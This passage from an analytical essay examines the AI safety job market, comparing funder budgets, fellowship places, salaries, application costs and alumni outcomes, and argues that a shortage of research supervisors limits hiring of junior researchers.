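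Neuroskeptic's objection applies here too, because not all fellows are looking for a job in the field. Some are students who will return to a degree, and others may decide during the fellowship that the work doesn't suit them. Their absence from the job market improves the odds for everyone else, but a backlog of fellows from earlier years makes the odds worse.

Researchers could get a much better figure by following everyone who finished a fellowship in a given year and checking two years later who had a job in the field, who had wanted one, and who was still applying. Without that data, the calculation supports only a fairly weak conclusion. Under most of these assumptions, AI safety has more openings per trainee than the faculty market, possibly several times as many.

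### How fast the money is growing

Nonprofits need funding to hire more people, so funders' budgets give some idea of whether growth will continue. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide from a platform for charitable grants, lists how much each of the main funders gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026. The figures below are from November 2026, and many are estimates.

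| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the 2026 figure represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Commitments, some lasting several years |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A target from a page that Longview has removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | An upper limit that includes some other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | A plan, with over $60M raised by August |
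| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Grants from its main 2026 round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | A first round with money from several donors |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | An estimate, and another by Manifund is $25M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Mostly academic research |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Small grants, partly with Coefficient Giving's money |
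| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | $10M | Part of a €50M commitment over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Grants by donors who use its platform |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund |

The columns add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, but these totals aren't reliable figures for the field's budget because Manifund warns that some money may appear in more than one row. For example, BlueDot received a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and now makes grants of its own. Astralis and Macroscopic are running a joint call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), worth about $10 million, and each could reasonably include it in its total.

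Grantees' announcements make double counting even easier. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI reported over $30 million in commitments during 2025 and thanked five principal supporters. Three of them, Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are already in the table, so adding FAR.AI's $30 million to their totals would count much of it twice.

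A more cautious comparison leaves out BlueDot, Lightcone Commons and Manifund, which largely pass on other donors' money. It also leaves out the OpenAI Foundation, Longview and Astralis, whose 2026 figures are estimates or targets, and GTR, which has no figure for 2025. The remaining funders gave about $500 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.2 billion in 2026, which is still roughly two and a half times as much.

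Coefficient Giving accounts for most of this. The foundation reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and that it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its 2025 figure is lower than Manifund's $409 million because Manifund added up two of the foundation's public grant lists, which cover a somewhat different range of work.

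Another of the foundation's totals is harder to reconcile. According to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), its chief executive expected it to give away $2 billion across all causes in 2026, with about half going to global health charities. That would leave less than $1 billion for AI safety, because biosecurity and animal welfare would also receive some of the remainder. Most likely, one figure is the money the foundation promises in a year and the other is the money it pays out.

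The difference matters because one commitment can cover several years of salaries. The large 2026 grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. If the foundation announces three years of funding at once, its commitments jump in the first year, but the grantee's payroll rises more gradually.

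Funding from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is even more uncertain. TNW reports that the foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, but AI resilience is only one of its three priority programmes, and it includes defences against biological threats and cyberattacks as well as the safety of AI models. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. By November it had not published a list of them, so Manifund's figure of $250 million is little more than an informed guess.

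None of these totals includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, and government institutes mostly have separate budgets too.

A budget that grows by 150% also won't necessarily pay for 150% more people. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to spend more on computing and offer higher salaries, and both raise the cost per researcher. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, an 80,000 Hours career guide, warns that much of the new money may take years to spend because too few grantmakers are available to evaluate proposals. Still, 40% growth looks modest next to these budgets. FAR.AI, for example, planned to expand from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year.

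Much of the future funding for AI safety depends on how well AI companies do. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that even funders outside those companies have much of their wealth tied to AI.

### Who decides how many people to train

Professors and departments usually admit PhD students for reasons unrelated to future faculty jobs. A professor with a new research grant needs people to run the experiments, and a department with large undergraduate courses needs teaching assistants. Students meet these needs right away, but whether a professorship is available six years later depends on hiring decisions at other universities.

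The US government doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, its main funder of medical research, around the turn of the century. *Decoupling of the minority PhD talent pool and assistant professor hiring*, which models the faculty market, notes that the number of biomedical PhDs then grew. A research grant can pay for a student or a postdoc for a few years, but it rarely pays for a permanent professorship, so more research funding can produce more candidates without producing nearly as many permanent jobs for them.

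In AI safety, the same foundations often pay for both training and the jobs that follow it. Coefficient Giving funds training programmes and the research nonprofits that hire their graduates, and it says the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. MATS, which says its purpose is to solve problems in the supply of talent, moved to three rounds a year in 2026 to expand its capacity. FAR.AI planned to use its new funding to hire at least 15 more researchers and to train at least 20 fellows a year.

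A funder in this position has good reason to notice when it is training too many people, because its grants are less useful if those people can't find work. It can also react faster than a PhD programme, which has obligations to its students for five or six years. A foundation that decides there are enough junior researchers can spend next year's training money on something else.

Funders can still get the numbers wrong. They have no reliable figure for openings per trainee either, and they can mistake a shortage of experienced people for a reason to train more beginners. Mentors may also like having fellows because fellows help with their research, as students do for professors. The split between more than 2,000 research places and about 300 for all other work suggests that the training programmes have followed applicants' interests at least as much as employers' needs.

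Funders can also respond to people by creating jobs for them. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. It also gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation under the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Through its Project Tailwind programme, Coefficient Giving is looking for more people who want to start organisations.

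These cases bear on the first of the five tests, whether the number of places stays fixed when there are more strong applicants. It clearly doesn't for people who can lead an organisation. An excellent mathematician who wants to be a professor needs a department with a vacant position, but Tsimerman could propose an idea and get funding for an entire institute.

A new fellow can't do that, and most applicants are much closer to the fellow's position than to Tsimerman's. They benefit indirectly if the new organisations hire juniors. But Coefficient Giving says it will keep turning down many good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets, and its grantees don't have to hire juniors just because its budget is larger.

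## What do people gain by winning a place, and what do they lose by missing out?

Most newcomers can't get funding for an institute built around them, so they compete for existing jobs. How much this hurts them depends on the gap between what winners and losers get, and on how much time and money they spend trying.

### What the jobs pay

The best-paid safety jobs are at AI companies. In 2026, OpenAI advertised for a *Researcher, Alignment* and Anthropic for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, each at up to $500,000 a year plus equity (shares in the company). An earlier Anthropic advertisement for the same role offered up to $340,000.

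Pay varies more among nonprofits. METR (2026) offers its research staff about the same salaries as the companies and is willing to pay exceptional people more. FAR.AI offers up to $190,000 in its advertisement for a *Research Scientist*, little more than half the lowest salary in Anthropic's range. The British government's AI Security Institute offers up to £135,000 in *Research Scientist, AISI*.

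The table compares these salaries with academic and ordinary industry pay. The postdoc figure is a rough estimate from Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers*. The two industry figures come from Pin's *AI compensation salary guide*, a recruiting company's blog post that cites US labor statistics and the staffing firm Robert Half.

| Position | Yearly pay | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
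| Postdoc in AI, US | About $50,000 | Estimate |
| Assistant professor of computer science, US | Usually over $100,000 | Typical nine-month salary |
| Software developer, US | $133,080 | Median |
| AI or machine-learning engineer, US | $170,750 | Middle of Robert Half's range |
| Research scientist, FAR.AI | $120,000–$190,000 | Advertised |
| Research staff, METR | $285,548–$503,116 | Advertised |
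| Alignment researcher, OpenAI | $295,000–$500,000 | Advertised, before equity |
| Alignment researcher, Anthropic | $350,000–$500,000 | Advertised, before equity |
| Research scientist, AI Security Institute | £85,000–£135,000 | Advertised |

Equity widens the gap considerably. Epoch AI estimates that ordinary researchers at the leading AI companies earn about $1 million a year in total pay, and that a few stars earn over $30 million. These estimates rely partly on press reports and a website that collects salary data, and they cover AI researchers in general, so safety researchers could earn less. METR is a nonprofit and has no shares to offer, so its total pay is well below the companies' even when it matches their salaries.

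British government pay looks modest next to this but is high for public research. The AI Security Institute's lowest technical grade pays at least £65,000, according to Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*. The base salary is £35,720, and the rest is an allowance for technical staff. By comparison, the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI and data science, advertised a fixed-term research job in 2026 at £45,505 to £51,241.

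A computer scientist who misses out on a professorship and joins an AI company will usually earn more than the person who got it. The professor gets tenure and the freedom to choose their research, and many people are willing to give up a lot of money for those. A historian who misses out on a professorship has no similar industry to join, so the comparison between AI safety and academia depends heavily on the academic field.

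### What fellowships pay

Some fellowships pay better than the jobs they lead to. Anthropic offered its 2026 fellows $3,850 a week for four months, a rate of about $200,000 a year, which is above the top of FAR.AI's range for a permanent research scientist. In Britain the stipend was £2,310 a week, a rate of about £120,000 a year, which would be a good salary at the AI Security Institute.

MATS pays less, but its stipend is rising, from about $5,400 a month in summer 2026 ($15,000 for twelve weeks) to $6,400 a month in the January 2027 round. MATS will also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing for each technical fellow. Rejected applicants have to find that computing power elsewhere or choose a cheaper project, so a fellow may gain more from the computing budget than from the stipend.

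### The cost of trying

Suppose someone could earn $133,000 a year as a software developer. The table shows roughly how much pre-tax pay they would give up by doing something else for a while.

| Alternative | Pay received | Developer pay given up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years as a postdoc | $150,000 | $399,000 | −$249,000 |
| Twelve weeks at MATS | $18,000 | $31,000 | −$13,000 |
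| Four months as an Anthropic fellow | $67,000 | $44,000 | +$23,000 |
| Seven months of full-time applications | $0 | $78,000 | −$78,000 |

Free housing and meals in Berkeley or London probably offset most of the loss at MATS. A postdoc's loss comes on top of five or six years on a PhD student's stipend.

A postdoc can lower a person's earnings long after it ends. *The impact of postdoctoral training on early careers in biomedicine* (Kahn and Ginther, 2017) followed people with American biomedical doctorates. Those who did a postdoc and then left academia earned about a fifth less over the first 15 years after the PhD than people who had gone straight into other jobs. Employers outside universities apparently didn't pay extra for the additional training. The data mostly predate the boom in AI pay, and a machine-learning researcher who spends three years as a postdoc today probably gives up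 more.

The last row of the table is the worrying one for AI safety. The young career-changer from the first section spent seven months mainly on applications. A fellowship costs little or nothing, but someone who quits a job before getting a place can lose more in half a year than by doing several fellowships in a row.

### The hours behind each application

A student who blogs as yeedrag logged the time spent applying to seven AI safety programmes. The MATS application, which was rejected, took 22 hours: 4 on the general form, 13 on questions from individual mentors, 2 on a coding test and 3 on a research proposal for a mentor the student hadn't applied to. The Astra fellowship application took 17.5 hours, including a five-hour exercise to research a topic and prepare a presentation. The application for the ERA fellowship in Cambridge took only 3.5 hours, although the student believed that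 about 1% of applicants got in.

Astra accepted the coding test from MATS, which kept the total to about 61 hours, or a week and a half of full-time work. That is not much time for three offers, including ones from Astra and ERA, but this applicant was strong, with a published paper and a perfect score on the coding test. Someone who gets no offers may spend just as long and then repeat the whole process six months later.

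Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship* has a simple model for deciding whether an application is worthwhile. Pivotal runs a research fellowship and estimates that most people need two to four hours to apply. In the model, the expected value of applying is

P × (F + I − A) + V − C,

where P is the chance of acceptance, F is the stipend and other financial benefits, and I is the money value the applicant puts on things like contacts and doing good. A is what the applicant would otherwise earn during the fellowship, V is what they learn from applying, and C is the value of the hours spent.

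Pivotal gives the example of an early-career professional with a 10% chance of getting its fellowship. The fellowship is worth £7,500 in money and £10,000 in other ways, but they would give up £16,000 in salary. A place is therefore worth £1,500 to them, and a 10% chance of one is worth £150. If they value their time at £60 an hour, spend three hours applying and learn something worth £10, they lose £20 on average. If they finish in two hours, they gain £40.

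An undergraduate in another example has only a 2% chance but would give up just £3,000. If the intangible benefits are valued slightly lower, at £8,000, and the four hours spent applying at £20 each, the undergraduate gains £180 on average by applying. Under this model, people with little to lose should apply even when they expect to fail, which may partly explain why these programmes receive so many applications.

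A reader replied that many applicants are already applying to as many places as they have energy for, so an hour spent on Pivotal is taken from another application, perhaps one with better odds. A long run of rejections is also discouraging. Pivotal answered that people can account for this by setting a higher value on their time. Pivotal also acknowledges that each new application slightly lowers everyone else's chances, but the calculator leaves this out. If each application takes three hours and 3.5% are accepted, applicants together spend about 86 hours for every place.

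Hiring takes longer than this, but employers pay candidates for some of that time. FAR.AI asks applicants for research scientist roles to do a programming test, a short call and two interviews, then a paid trial of one or two weeks. METR promises on its *Careers* page to pay for work tests and trials in most cases. But even a paid trial is hard to fit around an existing job.

### What happens to fellows afterwards

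When MATS advertised its summer 2026 round, it said that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. It now says 75%. Both figures could have been right when MATS published them, since the newest alumni have had less time to find work.

"Working in AI safety" can mean having an insecure position. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* describes fellows who had stayed on for extra months of funded research. Within five months of finishing, 61% worked full-time on AI safety. But a third of the group were independent researchers, only 6% had jobs at technical safety organisations, and 17% hadn't found employment. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. The group was small. The results also date from December 2024, before the recent growth in funding, so today's fellows may well do better.

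Alumni surveys tend to overstate success because successful people are more likely to answer them. MATS received 123 responses in 2025 and treats the results as an upper bound for this reason. Its analysis also gives inconsistent figures for the share of respondents at AI safety organisations. The table shows at least 83% for every cohort, while the written summary puts the share between 50% and somewhat over 80%.

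The same survey asked alumni how MATS had helped them. The most common answer was better research or technical skills, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger résumé with 30, professional connections with 24 and a reference from a mentor with 21. Better skills make a person more useful wherever they work, while a better reference mostly helps them get ahead of someone else. If a fellowship mainly provides that kind of advantage over others, rejected applicants may be worse off than if the programme didn't exist.

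In *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Clay looked beyond MATS at more than 600 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships, and also estimated that about 80% of alumni were still in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. Clay calls the result directional because it relied partly on AI tools and on quick personal judgements about who counted. The sample includes perhaps a third to a half of all alumni. People who left the field may be less likely to mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, which would make the true share lower.

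Anthropic's fellowship leads most directly to a job at an AI company. In its January 2026 advertisement, Anthropic said that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer. It now says that over 35% of past fellows joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. The first figure includes people who turned down their offers. More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, and even the lower share is a high success rate for such well-paid jobs. Anthropic says that "many more" found safety work elsewhere but doesn't give a number.

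### What happens to people who are turned down

Hardly anyone has measured what people gain from a place or lose by missing out. For *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), Thomas-Walters, a specialist in programme evaluation, examined 17 programmes, including MATS, Astra and Anthropic's fellowship. None had published a follow-up of the people it rejected or compared its fellows with any similar group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results.

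Without a comparison, an 80% success rate is weak evidence of what a fellowship adds. Thomas-Walters notes that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that determined might have entered the field anyway. She also asks whether a fellow's employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good. If so, the fellowship changed who got the job without adding anyone to the field, and a rejected applicant may have lost a job to a fellow.

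A MATS representative replied that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, and that the strongest applicants would presumably take a better offer if they had one. This is reasonable, but it makes it more important to know what happens to rejected applicants. Rejection may delay near-misses by a year before they find safety jobs, or it may lead most of them to give up on a safety career.

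Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed, a method called regression discontinuity. The two groups should be about equally able, so a large difference in their careers eighteen months later would probably come from the fellowship. The programmes already have the application scores, and much of the career information is public. Each programme is small, so several would have to combine their data, and past applicants would have to consent.

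Rejection letters do little to help applicants judge their prospects. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) compares letters from about 20 organisations, and nearly all the letters encourage people to reapply. Almost half recommend BlueDot, which is frustrating for someone who has already taken its courses. A few programmes do better. MATS sent long, personalised feedback to one applicant who reached the third stage, and Horizon, a policy programme, invites its best rejected applicants to an all-expenses-paid workshop in Washington.

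### How good is the fallback?

People with strong machine-learning skills have a good fallback if they miss out on a safety job. An AI engineer's job at $170,000 pays about as much as a research post at FAR.AI, and some people who trained for safety research have gone into better-paid work developing AI. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists two alumni on Anthropic's pretraining team, which builds the underlying models, though one described the job as a mix of alignment and pretraining.

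Machine-learning skills also transfer into safety work. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* role offers $380,000 to $500,000 plus equity and doesn't require previous safety experience. Someone who misses a fellowship can therefore spend two years as a machine-learning engineer and apply again with a better record. An academic who leaves for industry usually finds it much harder to come back, because hiring committees want recent publications. People who miss out in technical AI safety lose less of what they invested, so in this respect the field looks much less like a tournament than most of academia.

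Rejected applicants don't get the training a fellowship would have given them, so their other options depend on the skills they already have. A software engineer can go back to a similar job, while a recent graduate has to find a first one, and AI may be making that harder. It's less clear who outside the field would hire someone for what they learned in a year of studying AI policy. And people who applied because they wanted to reduce the danger from AI may be disappointed with an ordinary engineering job, even if it pays well.

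The high pay in industry also supports the opposite reading, because some safety jobs are at AI companies. A safety researcher at Anthropic may earn several times as much as one at FAR.AI for fairly similar work, and also gets more computing power and direct access to the newest models. In a career survey discussed under *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, the three most popular organisations were Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Their safety teams probably have no more than a few hundred people in total, so if most trainees still want those jobs, competition must be very strong.

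Gross and Bergstrom's model of scientific competition also predicts that more people pursue the top prize as the gap between it and the ordinary one grows. But jobs outside AI companies can be prizes too. If Clay's estimate is roughly right, most alumni who stay in the field work for nonprofits. Some of them presumably tried to join a company first, and others would refuse to work for one at any salary. A well-funded nonprofit can also match the companies' base pay, as METR does, although few seem to do so.

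Each reading is right about a different group of people. A good engineer who fails to get any safety job loses some time and perhaps a sense of purpose, but rarely a livelihood. The gap in rewards is largest within the field, between the few hundred people at the AI companies and most of the rest.

### Jobs without tenure

A job on a lab safety team is less secure than a tenured professorship. Like most private jobs in the United States, OpenAI's alignment post is "at-will", so the company can end it at any time for almost any lawful reason. OpenAI also reserves the right to change the salary if the team or the company does badly.

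OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and within days OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike said publicly that safety had taken second place to new products. Later that year OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how well the company and the world were prepared for more powerful AI. In February 2026 it broke up a small team called Mission Alignment and gave its members other roles.

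These decisions didn't end safety work at OpenAI, which was still recruiting for its alignment and agent safety teams in 2026. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he is now listed as a possible mentor for fellows. Experienced safety researchers have generally found new jobs, but they can't count on continuing the research they were hired to do. Unlike a tenured professor, who can work on an unfashionable problem for thirty years, a researcher on a lab safety team may have to drop one when the company reorganises. Those who leave over it then compete with newcomers for jobs at other organisations.

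## If money is growing, what holds hiring back?

The main funders of AI safety expected to give more than twice as much in 2026 as in 2025, yet employers in the field still turn away most applicants. Many of those employers say that they could pay another junior researcher but that nobody has time to supervise one.

If they are right, AI safety resembles nursing, where schools turn away qualified students because they lack teachers, and today's trainees will create openings for others once they learn to supervise. The evidence supports this explanation better for some employers than for others.

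### How a shortage of supervisors makes employers selective

A junior researcher needs someone to help them choose a question, spot a flawed experiment and decide when to drop an idea. Once an organisation's senior researchers have as many juniors as they can guide well, it can't make good use of another beginner. It can still use someone who needs almost no guidance, so the employers that MATS interviewed in late 2025 looked for people who could set their own direction and contribute straight away.

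A new employee who turns out to need close supervision also takes up time that colleagues were already short of. Employers therefore rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they trust.

The economist Luis Garicano's 2000 model helps show why independence is worth so much. As Geerolf, another economist, summarises it, managers help workers with problems they can't solve alone, and the managers' limited time caps the size of the firm.

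Suppose a senior researcher can spend 12 hours a week helping others. Each person on the team runs into ten problems a week, and each problem they can't solve takes an hour of the senior researcher's time. The senior researcher can then supervise three people who each get stuck on four problems a week, or 12 people who each get stuck on only one.

An organisation with plenty of money but little senior time would much prefer researchers who need less supervision. It might turn down a beginner who would do excellent work with four hours of help a week, because the same four hours could support four trained researchers.

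This may also be how some safety teams manage to be so large. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd said that some managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and that one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. Nobody could give 18 beginners four hours each, since that would take 72 hours a week. According to Kidd, fast-growing organisations ask whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management, and whether that person could soon manage others.

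### What employers told MATS

John Teichman did all 23 of the late 2025 interviews for MATS, mostly with team leads, programme leads and founders. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and they included AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, government bodies and funders. Most of the interviews were about technical work, so the findings on policy jobs come from fewer people.

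MATS describes the result as a synthesis of impressions and gives no counts, so a reader can't tell whether 10 or 20 of the 23 people blamed a lack of supervisors. MATS also has an interest in the answer, because its purpose is to produce researchers who need less supervision, and its write-up ends with a request for donations. The finding may well be right, but counts would make it more convincing.

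Earlier, in the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 researchers, leaders, funders and policy experts for MATS to check the common claim that AI safety was mainly short of research leaders. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, based on these interviews of half an hour to two hours each, found this only partly true. The claim applied mostly to mid-sized organisations, and even there people skills were often more useful than deep insight into research strategy. Organisations with fewer than ten staff were generally short of money instead, and began to need extra managers as they approached about 20 people.

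By late 2025, MATS described the lack of supervisors as a major bottleneck for technical organisations in general. The growth in funding could explain the change, since a small organisation that can suddenly afford ten more researchers soon has the management problems of a mid-sized one. But different people led the two studies, and neither reported how many employers had the problem, so the change may be smaller than it looks. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS said it hadn't formally checked. Its impression was that technical employers still mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an existing research programme, though they now expected better judgement too.

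Hiring a research manager can make a senior researcher's time go further. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, a newsletter post from January 2026, calls research management "a substantial bottleneck". The job requires management experience, good people skills and some familiarity with safety research, but people who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves. The post suggests project managers and executive coaches as good candidates.

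80,000 Hours based the post on a conversation with Kidd, though it added that other leaders in the field said similar things. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on the field's hiring needs, also concludes that senior researchers are scarce. Its author warns that, except on grantmakers, most of the evidence draws heavily on Kidd and MATS. Several publications therefore agree partly because they repeat one well-connected organisation's view.

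### Penrose and Lucas on the limits of management

Economists have long argued that management can limit a firm's growth even when the firm has money and customers. Edith Penrose argued this in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). As Kor and Mahoney (2004) explain her view, the supply of top managers and technical staff is the bottleneck on how fast a firm can grow in a given period. New people need experience of the firm and of each other, which they can get only by working there. A firm that expands faster than they can gain this experience becomes less efficient.

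The managers a firm already has determine how many new ones it can absorb. Penrose wrote that this sets "a fundamental and inescapable limit" on the firm's expansion "at any time", as quoted in slides hosted by the economics blog Organizations and Markets (2009).

Penrose's limit is on how fast a firm can grow. Managers who spend this year training new colleagues will have more help next year, so a firm can still become very large if it grows gradually.

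*On the Size Distribution of Business Firms* (Lucas, 1978) models who becomes a manager and how large a firm each manager runs. People in the model differ in managerial talent. The most talented become managers and the rest work for them. Each extra employee adds less than the one before, because the manager divides the same attention among more people. Economists call the number of people a manager can direct the span of control.

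Managers don't always have to divide their attention. Jovanovic (1993), who extended Lucas's model to firms with several products, notes that a manager's know-how can serve more than one product at a time. Similarly, a senior researcher whose juniors all work on related questions can advise them in one group meeting, as some MATS mentors do. So a research group can probably be larger if its focus is narrow.

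In Lucas's model, a shortage of managers raises their pay, which draws more people into managing and partly corrects the shortage. This correction may be weaker in AI safety. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, people who lead an organisation in the field often get no more reward than they would as technical researchers, despite the added risk and responsibility. A researcher who would make a good manager therefore has little reason to switch.

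### How fast can supervision capacity grow?

Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers and each supervises three juniors. After three years, one of each three juniors can supervise others, while the other two work independently or leave. The field now has 200 seniors, who can take on 600 juniors instead of 300. Supervision capacity doubles every three years, so it grows by about 26% a year (2^(1/3) − 1).

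This assumes no senior leaves. If 10% left each year, the growth rate would be 1.26 × 0.9 − 1, or about 13%, and capacity would take five and a half years to double. The other assumptions affect the result just as much.

| Change to the example | Growth in capacity |
|---|---|
| No change | 26% a year |
| 10% of seniors leave each year | 13% a year |
| Only half of the seniors produce a new supervisor | 14% a year |
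| Juniors learn to supervise in two years | 41% a year |
| Two juniors in three learn to supervise | 44% a year |

The AI safety workforce grew by roughly 40% a year between the 2022 and 2025 headcounts. At that rate, it would be 2.7 times as large after three years, but the number of supervisors in the original example would only double, so each would have about four juniors instead of three. Employers can avoid this extra load on supervisors by recruiting experienced researchers from other fields, or juniors who need less help.

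Even with capacity growing by 26% a year, the queue could be very long. The 2025 headcount included 600 technical researchers. Suppose 150 of them can supervise and the other 450 are juniors who each need a supervised position for three years. About 150 positions would open up each year as juniors finish, and growth would add nearly 120 more. Those 270 openings compare with roughly 2,250 research fellowship places expected in 2026, or about one opening for every eight fellowship places.

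The figure for engineering faculty is also 0.12. The match is a coincidence, because nobody has counted how many safety researchers can supervise, and fellows who need little supervision can enter the field in other ways. Still, a beginner waiting for a supervisor could face odds as bad as those of getting a professorship.

AI safety hiring differs from the academic job market in what happens after someone gets a place. Many engineering PhDs could supervise students well, but training more of them doesn't create the professorships they would need to do so.

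In the AI safety example, one junior in three learns to supervise, and each who does opens three places. Each junior hired therefore opens one place on average, which replaces the one they took. But the applicant they displaced has to wait about three years for it, and someone must be willing to pay the salary.

### Fellowships seem to have plenty of mentors

MATS doesn't struggle to find mentors, although a shortage of supervisors should make that hard for fellowships. It accepted all mentor applicants in summer 2022, but only 27% for its winter 2026 programme. It has also added mentors much faster than fellows. The numbers below come from MATS's *Summer 2022*, *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026* programme pages.

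| Programme | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 (planned) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

These ratios don't prove that each mentor could take more fellows. Several mentors may share one project, and some may have time for only one person. But it would be hard to argue that a lack of willing mentors stops MATS from growing.

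Kidd said on the podcast Into AI Safety that 275 people had applied to mentor in a MATS summer programme and that MATS had to reject about 80% of them. If he meant summer 2026, for which MATS announced 100 mentors, the share was probably closer to two-thirds. About 30 advisers review the applicants, and MATS also tries to cover a range of research topics, so it can reject a capable mentor if it already has enough mentors in their area. Kidd said that at least 100 of those it rejected, and perhaps 150, were good enough, and that he had shared their names with other programmes. Yet in the same conversation he called mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety.

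A single mentor can also work with many people. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has had about 60 MATS fellows. According to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), he planned to choose the next fellows through a five-week online trial, with about 32 candidates taking part and about eight of them continuing to the full programme.

Other programmes have expanded quickly too. Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, apparently without lowering its standard. SPAR took about 300 people in one recent round, although it is remote, pays no stipend and can be done alongside other work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. If those fellowships have counted their mentors' time correctly, something other than a shortage of supervision must be keeping the places empty.

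### Mentoring a fellow and managing an employee

Kidd's two statements are easier to reconcile if mentoring a fellow takes much less time than managing an employee. MATS expects mentors to spend at least an hour a week on each fellow, which comes to 12 hours over a twelve-week programme. According to MATS, two or three hours a week is not uncommon at the Alignment Research Center, but even three hours a week comes to only 36. An employee who needs four hours a week would take up about 180 hours in a 45-week year, and might need nearly as many the year after.

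A mentor also avoids most of a manager's other work. MATS pays the fellow and shares the day-to-day support, and the arrangement ends automatically after three months. An employer has to find new work for someone whose project has failed, deal with poor performance and sometimes dismiss people. Many researchers would gladly mentor a fellow but have neither the time nor the wish to manage an employee, so the 275 people who volunteered to mentor could include very few potential managers.

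Even a fellow with a good paper can look risky to hire, because a short fellowship also leaves employers unsure how much supervision the person needs. Some employers told MATS that three-month projects were often too short to separate independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

The growth of fellowships is therefore weak evidence of how many beginners employers can take. If fellowships grow faster than the jobs that follow them, more people will move from one fellowship to another.

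### Employers that grow quickly anyway

Some employers grow much faster than 26% a year. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size every year and that FAR.AI was doubling. They couldn't grow that fast by hiring beginners and waiting three years for some of them to become supervisors, but they can recruit experienced people from elsewhere, give each manager a larger team, or divide supervision between several people. According to Kidd, Google partly separates research management from people management, as MATS tries to do.

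Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how AI models work internally, wrote in *Circuits Updates* (2024) that management capacity would probably limit its growth. The team called manager its most important open role and said the job had been hard to fill because it required skill in managing people as well as research or engineering experience.

Anthropic advertised for a manager to work closely with a research lead on its interpretability team, turn the team's ideas into concrete goals and look after people's careers and performance. By April 2026, the listing, *Research Manager, Interpretability* (2026), only invited expressions of interest. Anthropic wrote that the team had no open posts for research managers but was still hiring research engineers and scientists.

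The team had evidently found enough managers for now, or had learned to work with fewer. This is only one team at a rich company that many people want to join, and a nonprofit might take longer. Still, the example suggests that an employer can relieve a shortage of managers in two years if it tries hard.

Fast growth at AI companies may further limit hiring elsewhere. When an experienced researcher leaves a nonprofit for Anthropic, the nonprofit also loses a supervisor and may have to stop taking on juniors. The move doesn't increase the total number of supervisors in the field.

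### Other reasons why employers don't hire

Some of the larger organisations in the MATS interviews had enough people to supervise new staff but couldn't hire because of internal headcount rules. These rules are probably AI safety's closest equivalent to a faculty line. A growing company can relax them much more easily than a university can create a professorship, but a rejected applicant can't control when it does.

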